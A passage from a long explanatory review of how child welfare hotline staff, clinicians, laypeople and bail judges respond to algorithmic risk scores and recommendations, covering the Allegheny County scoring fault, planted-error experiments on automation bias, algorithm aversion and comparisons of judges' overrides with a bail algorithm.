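A worker who covered up the score and decided from the file and the phone call alone might well, across many reports, investigate 60% of the underestimated families and 30% of the others, as the hotline staff did, without noticing that any score was wrong. For example, two families might both have a shown score of 13, which is correct for one, while the other should have had 18 because the queries missed its long history. The worker would read that history and be more likely to investigate the second family.

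The 2022 regression is a better test because it compares families with the same assessed score. If workers trusted the score on the screen, they would investigate underestimated families less often than correctly scored ones, and the odds ratio would be below 1. If they ignored the score or corrected every error, they would treat the two groups alike, and the ratio would be 1. The regression can therefore provide evidence against blind trust, but it cannot distinguish correcting a score from ignoring it. The actual ratio was 1.7, which none of these behaviors would produce, so something else about the underestimated families must have made staff investigate them more.

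There is some direct evidence that the score itself had little effect on workers' decisions. Before the tool existed, nobody could see the assessed score, but the odds of an investigation already rose by about 7% for each point of it, because workers were reading many of the same records that the models used. That slope barely changed after the tool arrived (the estimated change was −0.002). However, for reports that qualified for a flag, the odds of an investigation roughly tripled relative to those of other reports (the coefficient was 1.170). Staff went from investigating 65% of these reports to 77%, while the share for all other reports fell from 61% to 49%. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016, so a slow trend is an unlikely cause.

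The flag does not fully explain this, since most of these reports never displayed one, and a missing flag lowered the odds of an investigation by only about a fifth. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most reports missing the flag they should have had still showed a fairly high score, and that the tool may have made staff more attentive to a family's history in general. When they let the effect of the displayed score vary along the scale, they found an added effect among high scores. The workers seem to have taken notice of high scores and judged the remaining reports much as before, while investigating fewer of them.

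Such behaviour would explain the results for underestimated scores even if nobody detected an error. If workers would make the same decision with or without a score of 6, showing them a 6 by mistake does no harm.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of child welfare caseworkers discussing cases, and its findings fit this reading. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to attribute the conflict to the algorithm's old data and lack of context, and they rarely changed their decision. The most striking contrast in the Allegheny data, 60% against 30%, is for shown scores of 11 to 15, the kind of score these caseworkers disregarded. However, the transcripts are not about miscalculated scores,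 and caseworkers could have given the same explanations for disagreeing whether the score was right or wrong.

It made no difference to the families affected by the fault whether the worker recognized that the score was wrong or never looked at it, but it makes a large difference to an agency. Staff who disregard scores avoid the bad ones, as do staff who correct them, but they get no benefit from the good ones, so the agency could save itself the cost of the tool.

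Neither the researchers nor the county managed to reproduce the fault. If they had, the researchers could have separated the two explanations by calculating the wrong score that each report from 2015 would have received. They could then have checked whether workers were already investigating the "underestimated" families more often that year, when there was no score to look at. A field experiment that varies whether staff see the score, such as *Better Together?* (2025), is another way to measure what the score adds.

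### Which families had wrong scores

The unexplained part of the 1.7 probably comes from the kind of family that the fault affected. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero, so the fault could remove the most information from the calculation for families with a history of earlier reports, convictions or treatment. The researchers trained two models to predict the size of the error from the other data, and both did much better than guessing, so the fault did not affect families at random.

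Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that underestimated families may have been at greater risk than correctly scored families with the same assessed score. They argue that the regression can still rule out indiscriminate trust in the shown score, since workers evidently used something other than that score. That seems right, but the shown scores may still have influenced workers to a lesser degree. If, without the scores, workers would have had 2.5 times the odds of investigating these families, a ratio of 1.7 would mean that the low scores had deterred some investigations. The regression does not estimate what the ratio would have been without the scores.

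They also check the workers' decisions against the results of the investigations. If families whose risk was underestimated were more likely to need services, workers were right to have them investigated more often. The county says that investigators never see the score, so a low score could not have influenced them directly. This evidence is useful but has several weaknesses.

Agency staff decide whether to accept a family for services. They read many of the same records as the call workers and may share their outlook, so their decision is not an independent measure of whether a child was in danger. The measure also counts a reopened case as a success, and only a family with an earlier case can have one reopened. Because the fault tended to erase family histories, families whose risk was underestimated were probably more likely to have an earlier case, which may explain some of the difference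 in outcomes.

Selective labels are a problem here too, since nobody knows how many of the underestimated families whose reports staff closed would have needed help. If a high share of investigations led to services, that could even be a bad sign, because low scores may have made workers investigate only when the file was alarming. The same figures would appear if the families were at greater risk and workers had handled them perfectly.

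The researchers recomputed the assessed scores from later records, which could include information added by an investigation. If an investigator found that another adult with a long criminal history was involved, the assessed score might rise. Some families would then look "underestimated" because staff had decided to investigate them, which is the decision the study is trying to explain. The researchers expect such changes to have had little effect on the scores compared with the faulty queries. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the effect of the queries alone.

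The researchers also tested their results with different types of regression and with only the data from after the tool arrived. They compared the three months before its introduction with three months from December 2016, skipping the period when the tool gave newborns a score of zero. They also gave extra weight to particular months, workers or scores. In the logistic regressions on these different periods, the coefficient for underestimated scores was between about 0.53 and 0.67. The reweighted estimates were mostly stable from month to month, though the coefficient was unusually large for January. The reweighting also showed that a straight-line model described the data poorly, so the researchers fitted flexible curves, with similar results. According to these curves, the odds of an investigation rose as the underestimate grew to about five points and then levelled off, so even large errors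 did not visibly lower the odds. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one statistical model. But no choice of model can make the fault random, and the checks would not distinguish these workers from workers who could not see the score.

### How workers reached their decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because the county's data system still showed them each family's real history, even though the fault affected the data that reached the models. Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. The researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

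They add that the tool displayed no inputs or explanation. If it had, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped consulting the records. The remark implies that workers had not noticed the fault, which lasted well over a year. If staff had regularly compared scores with records and found errors, somebody would probably have reported the problem.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors at the hotline. The staff said they decided whether to override a score mainly from the details of the allegation and the circumstances of the call, including who was calling and why. A family might have a high score because of repeated reports, and the worker might conclude that two separated parents were reporting each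 other out of spite. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was staying with the child. The tool had no information about the relative, and staff sent the report for investigation.

One story describes a fully corrective override, in which a worker found a wrong input and worked out which way it had pushed the score. She thought the score was high mainly because the calculation wrongly included the child's father, who she knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score.

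Kawakami and colleagues say that their observations support the explanation in the 2020 paper. The observations do support the general idea that workers use information the tool lacks. But most of the examples involve facts that were in no database, so they provide little evidence of whether workers noticed zeros in place of recorded facts. The visits also took place in 2021, long after the county had fixed the fault and replaced the first version of the tool.

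The staff were poorly placed to check the score itself. Most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, partly because the county withheld details for fear that they would manipulate the inputs. They made up for this by guessing scores in advance as a game and by running the tool with and without a particular family member to see what changed. The results often surprised them. Some told the researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. That would help explain why a mistaken flag might sway staff even though a mistaken score did not.

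### Mistakes on Maryland's sentencing worksheets

Fogliato and colleagues name Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) as the earlier study closest to their own. That study used errors people had made when calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. A recommended sentence is not a risk score, but like the hotline staff, the judges saw a wrong number and were free to depart from it. Arithmetic errors are also probably closer to random than query failures that affect families with a long history.

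The judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The hotline staff did the opposite, if the weak result about flags is real. They resisted scores that were too low and, to some extent, followed flags that should not have been there.

People who were good at recognising errors should resist them in both directions. The lopsided results suggest that each group mainly resisted errors that went against its own inclination. Hotline staff may have been wary of missing an abused child, and judges may have been unwilling to impose a longer sentence than they thought fair. The flag's approval requirement could also explain the hotline results. Either way, resisting errors in one direction is not good evidence that people can detect them.

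### Gaps between groups

Both research groups also argue that staff made the tool's results less unequal. The figures from Fogliato and colleagues show the share of reports that staff investigated and the share that the tool would have selected by taking the highest-scoring reports up to the same total.

| | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports involving a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
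| Other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Neighbourhoods with at least 20% of households in poverty | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine points both before the tool and with it, and would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. The regression showed no sign that workers followed the recommendations more readily for one racial group than for another. The gap stayed the same because workers kept using the other considerations they had always used. This is what one would expect from staff who gave the score only moderate weight, whether or not they noticed any unfairness in the tool.

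Cheng and colleagues compared staff with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. The racial gap was 20 points under the rule and nine under the staff's decisions. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several children sharing one identification number. The same team repeated the analysis with better data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The staff's gap was still smaller, at 7.1 points compared with 17.9 for the rule, but the accuracy result reversed. The rule had originally been right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%, but the new figures were 48.4% for the rule and 50.4% for the staff. The researchers withdrew the claim that the tool was more accurate and said that no clear conclusion was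 possible.

Their measure of accuracy is rough. It treats an investigation as correct if the child went into foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, but the decision to investigate itself affects both outcomes. The study also uses corrected scores throughout, although staff saw the faulty ones until December 2017. Some of the apparent disagreement with the tool is therefore disagreement with scores that nobody had seen. Similarly, the study found that supervisors closed the reports of 21% of the children who should have been flagged, but in many of those cases the supervisors had no flag to override.

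A smaller gap in investigation rates also doesn't mean that decisions were fairer or more accurate. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that if one group of children faces more danger, equal rates would leave some children in that group without help.

Rittenhouse (2026) disputes that the tool left the racial gap unchanged, finding that it reduced the differences between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. The county's summary describes an earlier draft, which lists two of the tool's developers as co-authors. The draft compares reports that the tool covered with reports that it did not affect, and includes data from 2019 and 2020, when the county was using later versions. Either the comparison or the later data could explain why the result differs from the 2022 result. If the finding holds, staff using later versions gave the tool more weight than workers appear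 to have given it in 2016 and 2017.

### The tool today

The county still uses the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that staff weigh the score alongside their experience when they decide whether to investigate, offer services or take some less intrusive step. A second version replaced the first in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), and later versions have dropped the re-referral model.

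The display staff see has also changed. According to the county's 2024 summary, it now shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number when a household scores 18 to 20 and has a child under 16. It shows "low-risk protocol" when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. The software preselects an investigation for the high-risk group and closure for the low-risk group, but supervisors regularly change the selection.

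In 2016 and 2017, a call worker and supervisor could send a family whose score was too low for investigation without overruling the software. Today, if a query returned zeros, the family could fall into the low-risk group, and staff would have to overrule the software to investigate. The old data cannot show how often they would do so, because low scores did not then carry a default against investigation. The closest comparison in that data is the mistaken flag, which workers resisted least.

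## Do people notice errors that experimenters plant in a score?

The fault in Allegheny County mostly affected families with long histories, so the effect of a wrong score is hard to separate from the effect of the family's circumstances. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a wrong score. If one group reads a defendant's file with a score of 3 and another reads the same file with a score of 9, only the score or chance can explain a difference between their average judgements. In most such experiments, people's judgements move towards the wrong score, even among clinicians who have the evidence in front of them.

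Comparing courts that use a risk score with courts that don't is no substitute for an experiment. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) point out in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* that these courts also differ in their laws, judges and defendants, and that a court may have adopted the score because it already cared more about accuracy.

Some experiments show people a real model's predictions instead of planting errors, then compare the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. These experiments randomize who sees the advice, but not which cases have wrong advice. Models tend to fail on unusual cases, which people may also find difficult.

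### Laypeople and recidivism scores

In 2019 Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo ran two experiments with COMPAS, the risk tool from the Wisconsin case. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, and showed them short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. Participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years.

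The first experiment used the real scores. A third of the 225 participants saw only the profiles and were right 54.2% of the time. Another third also saw the COMPAS score and were right 51.0% of the time. The rest saw the score with a warning modelled on the one the Wisconsin court had recommended, and were right 53.5% of the time. These differences could easily be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

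In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo altered the scores. One group saw every score lowered by three points and another saw every score raised by three, within the limits of 0 and 10. Both groups rated the same 40 defendants, but the average risk rating was 3.88 with lowered scores and 5.96 with raised ones.

An anchoring index measures this pull by dividing the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between the numbers they saw. At zero the numbers have no effect, and at 100% the answers move as far as the numbers do. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average of 57%, but the group averages seem to imply something nearer 40%, since the two versions of a score were six points apart except near the ends of the scale. Either figure is large, and experience may offer little protection. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents inspected a house and estimated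 its value after seeing either a high or a low asking price. The agents' index was 41%, compared with 48% for business students. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals throw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a hypothetical case. The average sentence was eight months after a high throw and five months after a low one.

Adjusting a judgment towards a risk score is often sensible, whereas adjusting it towards a dice roll is always a bias, because the roll contains no information about a shoplifter. COMPAS predicted better than the participants did, and they had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered its scores. The experiment shows that people given a few lines of text don't detect an error of three points out of ten, but they probably had no way to detect it.

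A rating can move without changing the prediction. Someone who raises a rating from 6 to 8, for example, probably expected a new crime already. So the two experiments don't necessarily conflict, even though real scores left accuracy unchanged and altered ones moved the ratings a long way.

Ben Green's doubts about human oversight come partly from experiments with unaltered scores. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the chance that a released defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and 732 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each worker judged 40 people. The profiles contained everything the models used, and the defendants' profiles also included race and gender.

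To measure reliance, Green and Chen compared each participant's answer with the average answer of people who had not seen the score. If that average was 30%, the score was 50% and a participant said 40%, she had moved half the distance to the score, so its influence was 0.5. They then checked whether influence was greater when the score was closer to the actual outcome. They tested five ways of presenting the score in each of two tasks, for a total of ten conditions. As the score's accuracy rose, reliance increased in one condition, decreased in three and showed no clear relationship in six. The increase occurred when borrowers' scores came with an explanation of the main factors, but the same kind of explanation had the opposite result for defendants.

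This is weaker evidence against the participants than it seems, because much of the measured quality of a prediction is luck, which they could not have foreseen. But some of it was foreseeable. Green and Chen measure quality as one minus the squared error, so a well-calibrated prediction of 10% scores 0.91 on average and one of 50% scores 0.75. Participants could have learned to rely on the tool most when it gave a low percentage, but mostly they did not.

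People still benefited from the score. Those who judged defendants without it earned 0.750 on average, those who saw it as a plain number earned 0.774, and the score's predictions alone would have earned 0.803. People can gain from a tool on average even if they are bad at telling its better predictions from its worse ones.

They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence in the plain-number condition was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had found a smaller difference in the same direction among 554 workers. Neither experiment planted errors, but the results suggest that a mistakenly high score would harm a Black defendant more than a white one.

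Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured how often advice changes a yes-or-no prediction. They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County would reoffend. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers told participants the program was right 68% of the time.

Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. Their initial predictions matched the program's in 72% of cases, which left 1,458 disagreements. They switched to the program's prediction in 340 of these, and in another 50 cases they changed a prediction that had matched the program's. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

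These figures also suggest that participants chose when to defer to the program about as well as they would have by chance. The rise in accuracy amounts to about 72 more correct predictions, so roughly 231 of the 390 changes were improvements and 159 were mistakes. Given the program's accuracy, it must have been right in about 64% of the disagreements. If participants had picked the same number of predictions to change at random, about 232 changes would have been improvements. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants' final predictions differed from the program's more often when COMPAS gave a middling score. But participants had formed most of those predictions before they saw any advice, so this doesn't show that they could recognise bad advice.

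The researchers also conclude that advice to predict "will not reoffend" had more effect than the opposite advice, because 260 changes went in that direction and 130 in the other. But there was more room for change in that direction. Before seeing the advice, participants had predicted a new crime 1,149 times when the program predicted none, and had predicted none only 309 times when the program predicted one. After the advice, the first kind of disagreement fell by 18% and the second by 26%, so when the program disagreed with participants, advice to predict a new crime had at least as much effect as advice to predict none.

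Advice changed few predictions here, while altered scores moved ratings by two points in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment. Part of the reason is that a yes-or-no answer hides small changes in people's estimates. Participants here had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they knew the advice was wrong in almost a third of cases. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports a similar gap between estimates and decisions in an experiment with 878 Americans who had jury experience. Warnings like those of the Wisconsin court changed their risk estimates and their confidence, but not whether they would grant bail, and didn't help them identify the defendants who reoffended.

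### Clinicians who could check the advice

Laypeople with a short profile have almost nothing to check a score against, while clinicians can examine the patient's X-ray or laboratory results and know from their training what to look for.

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two descriptions came without a model's predictions, six with them, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one that the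 researchers had deliberately biased.

Without a model, the clinicians judged correctly 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the damage from the biased model came from false alarms, or errors of commission, in which clinicians diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

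The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction, and the researchers had made the fault easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. With the explanations, participants recovered about two of the eleven points they had lost.

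Without explanations, a model with a planted bias lowered these clinicians' accuracy almost four times as much as a standard model raised it. If both effects stayed the same in practice, a hospital would be better off without the tool once more than about a fifth of the tool's predictions had a similar bias. With explanations, the limit would be about a third.

The effect of wrong advice was much larger in mammography. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), studied radiologists who graded mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which describes how suspicious an image is. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of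 the other 40 were wrong.

The last column below is a rough calculation of how often each group would be right overall if 70% of suggestions were correct, as in those 40 cases.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
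| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the tool's right suggestions and corrected about a fifth of its wrong ones, so they were hardly more likely to override it when it was wrong. They would have done better to accept every suggestion, which would have made them right 70% of the time. Very experienced radiologists were selective enough to match the tool's accuracy or slightly beat it, but wrong suggestions still misled them more than half the time. Experience made a particular difference when the suggested category was too high. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the average bias toward those suggestions was 4 on the researchers' scale for inexperienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

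The fall in accuracy from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Right suggestions probably raised the 80% figure. If inexperienced radiologists would grade 60% of these mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions would have added 20 points and wrong ones would have taken away 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* counts it as a strength that the study compared each reader's results with that same reader's other results, but warns against applying the study's figures to practice because the tool was simulated.

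### What newer trials found

Those studies date from 2023 and simulated tools that grade or classify images. More recent trials include advice from large language models, which can give a doctor a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) is a randomised trial in which one group of physicians received error-free advice and another received advice with errors. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the advice. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial enrolled 50 physicians from June 2025, and the assessors who graded their answers did not know which advice each physician had received. A review for psychologists, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which physicians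 using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. This result is discouraging because training and the freedom to ignore the machine are the usual remedies.

Unlike the mammography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared people's judgments before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Participants interpreted X-ray examinations, then saw a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on examinations where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. These effects are far smaller than one might expect from the mammography figures. Because the gain from right advice exceeded the loss from wrong advice, the students would have benefited on average even from a tool that was right only half the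 time, provided they responded to it in the same way.

Participants in a 2026 pilot study, mostly nurses, seem to have noticed something wrong without acting on it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) asked clinicians how far they trusted a recommendation and whether they accepted it. They trusted incorrect recommendations less on average, yet accepted half of them. The paper suggests that they may have done so because a recommendation seemed plausible, saved effort or was hard to verify. Since people can evidently notice an error without correcting it, a survey that only asks staff whether they trust a tool could miss whether they correct its errors.

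Some recent evidence is more encouraging. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, though they relied little on the AI overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, possibly the same one, in which wrong advice still made them less accurate than they were without help. People can reject wrong advice more often than correct advice and still do worse with wrong advice than with none.

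### Why hotline workers seem to do better

Hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated families whose risk had been underestimated more often than correctly scored families with the same assessed score. There was no similar pattern in the experiments, and several differences between the settings could explain why.

The most obvious difference is in the information people had. Green and Chen's participants read the same facts that the model had used. To spot a wrong score, they would have had to estimate the model's weights in their heads and notice that the score didn't fit. A hotline worker could open the family's records and ask the caller questions. This difference is probably enough to explain why laypeople failed to correct planted errors, and it makes those experiments a poor guide to how professionals with access to a file would perform.

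A lack of independent evidence cannot explain the clinicians' results. Jabbour and colleagues gave participants the X-ray and laboratory results, and the radiologists in the mammography study had the image they were grading. Both groups could have reached the right answer without the advice, and often would have, but wrong advice still misled many of them. The ability to interpret the evidence does matter, since accuracy was 60 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice for inexperienced radiologists, and 37 points lower for very experienced ones. But 37 points is still a large difference, so independent evidence and long experience were not enough to protect radiologists from wrong advice.

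Participants in all these studies also knew that no defendant or patient would suffer from their mistakes. A worker who closes a report about a child in danger may have to live with the consequences, so she has more reason to read the file carefully. Small bonuses are a weak substitute for that responsibility. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants for correct predictions, and others under schemes that penalised one kind of mistake more heavily. Neither made people more responsive to the advice. Only paying them to follow it did, though each version had just 20 participants. Real responsibility could also make people follow the score more, if they expect less blame for a mistake when they agreed with the score. Nobody can ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so experiments are unlikely to settle this.

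Another explanation, which the Allegheny data support, is that hotline workers paid little attention to the score. Participants in an experiment see the score on a nearly empty screen, often as the only new item, so they can hardly avoid reading it. Hotline workers had already recommended a decision by the time they ran the tool. Their inattention would have made wrong scores less influential, and the same may be partly true of the dermatologists' low reliance on AI in general.

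Some of the difference may also come from how the Allegheny hotline study measures the effect of wrong scores. The experiments compare decisions on the same case with different scores, while the Allegheny study compares different families, so it could miss a moderate shift in decisions towards the wrong score. The few mistaken flags, which were harder to ignore than a number, do seem to have caused such a shift.

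Given the clinician studies, lack of information is only part of the explanation. It accounts for most of what the laypeople did, but the hotline workers' low reliance on the score explains their results at least as well. If that explanation is right, the experiments are a better guide than Allegheny, though still a rough one, to what would happen in an agency that persuaded its staff to take a score seriously. Green and Chen (2020) themselves say in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that experiments on Mechanical Turk are no substitute for evaluation in the places where people use these tools.

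### Giving up on a useful tool

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in 2015. Participants in their experiments made forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do, and then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive people's errors more readily than a model's.

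Because of selective labels, staff who work with risk scores see an unrepresentative sample of the scores' errors. A judge may well hear about a crime by a released defendant with a low score, but never learns that a detained defendant with a high score would not have committed one. A person who learns from visible errors will therefore come to distrust low scores in particular, whether or not low scores are less reliable.

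Even perfect feedback can mislead people. After every prediction, Green and Chen told one group what the defendant or borrower had done. For the first defendant, 43% of the participants gave exactly the tool's percentage, but over the remaining 39, an average of 26% did. Many moved to extreme answers, and predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common. When judging defendants, these participants ended up no more accurate than people who had never seen a score. Since a defendant either violates the terms of his release or doesn't, a forecast of 30% looks wrong whatever happens, even if it is the best forecast anyone could make. The participants seem to have concluded that more extreme predictions are better.

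Feedback does not always have this effect. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues revealed the outcome after each case, participants followed the advice about as often as before. This held when the researchers arranged the cases so that the early advice was mostly wrong, though with 20 people in each group they could have missed a modest change. People also do not start out hostile to algorithms. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), laypeople gave more weight to the same kind of advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the findings of Dietvorst and his colleagues, who studied what happens after people have watched a model fail.

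Professionals may not use a prediction tool enough to notice its errors. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026, *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*) offered public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and a good forecast could help them advise a client. They had expressed strong interest in advance, and tests showed that the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

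The researchers used interviews and a prediction quiz to investigate the reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change their routines for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, and some had ethical concerns about its design. Lawyers could have all of these objections without having seen the software make a mistake, so the experiment is not a clear case of the aversion that Dietvorst and his colleagues found. The objection about missing information is Meehl's broken-leg argument, applied far too widely. The lawyers did have information about their clients that the software lacked, but on average it did not make their predictions better than the software's.

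Public defenders had no duty to use the software, and it predicted sentences, not risk. Judges in Pennsylvania did have a risk tool for sentencing, but *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of judges and other court officials there, found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored it. The study also criticises other researchers for assuming without evidence that judges, police officers and government workers tend to rely on such tools uncritically.

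## Do judges who override bail recommendations predict better than the algorithm?

Judges who ignore a risk tool, as those in Pennsylvania did, reveal little about whether overrides improve decisions. Bail judges reveal more because they respond to risk scores but often override them. They are also legally required to consider little besides risk, and records show which released defendants returned to court and which were rearrested. Two teams have used such records to compare judges with an algorithm. One found that nearly all the judges it studied predicted worse than the algorithm. The other found that following the algorithm's recommendations would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed.

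### The decision and the recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is over. The judge can release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, set bail (money he loses if he fails to appear), or keep him in jail. A defendant who can't pay bail also stays in jail. No court has convicted these people yet, so judges are legally expected to release most of them. The main reason to detain someone is the risk of misconduct, which here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

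In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for a new arrest and releasing everyone else, usually with check-ins. The judge sees the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the tool doesn't use, such as the details of the charges, the defendant's address and any warning from a court officer that the defendant may harm someone.

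The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases, but judges released 54% of these defendants. They also detained 12% of the defendants the tool would have released. Overall, judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. The tool still influenced them, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

### Why these overrides are hard to grade

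Because of selective labels, nobody knows whether the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Depending on whether all or none of them would have, the share of judges in this city who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

When a judge releases a high-risk defendant, we can see the outcome, but a bad outcome doesn't prove that she predicted badly. She may agree that his risk is 40% and think that 40% is too low to justify jail. If so, she accepts the prediction but disagrees with the tool's designers about policy.

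### Comparing at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues control for disagreements about policy by giving the algorithm the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers but ranks defendants as the tool does would release the same people as this algorithm. Any difference in misconduct rates therefore comes from how the judge ranks defendants.

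In an invented example, a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800 of them.

| Defendants | Number | Misconduct if released | Judge's choice | Algorithm's choice at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, judge released | 700 | 91 | Release | Release |
| Low score, judge detained | 100 | Not observed | Detain | Release |
| High score, judge released | 100 | 33 | Release | Detain |
| High score, judge detained | 100 | Not observed | Detain | Detain |

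The judge's misconduct rate is 124 out of 800, or 15.5%. The algorithm's recommendations match her decisions for the first and last groups, so the comparison depends on the two groups in the middle. She does better than the algorithm only if the low scorers she detained were riskier than the high scorers she released in their place. We don't know how many of those 100 low scorers would have committed misconduct if released.

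Other judges' cases can be used to estimate how much misconduct the low scorers this judge detained would have committed. The judges in this city worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance, and they all saw similar people. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low scorers see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 12.5%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13% if a judge released every low scorer. Following the algorithm would therefore have meant releasing 800 people, with 104 cases of misconduct. The 700 low scorers whom the judge released account for 91 of these, so the 100 she detained would have added only 13. By detaining them and releasing 100 high scorers instead, she caused 20 extra cases of misconduct while releasing the same number of people.

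The researchers used data from all 62 judges to draw such lines for a series of score cutoffs. This gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%. At the lower cutoffs, at least one judge usually released everybody, so the researchers hardly had to extrapolate.

### How the judges did

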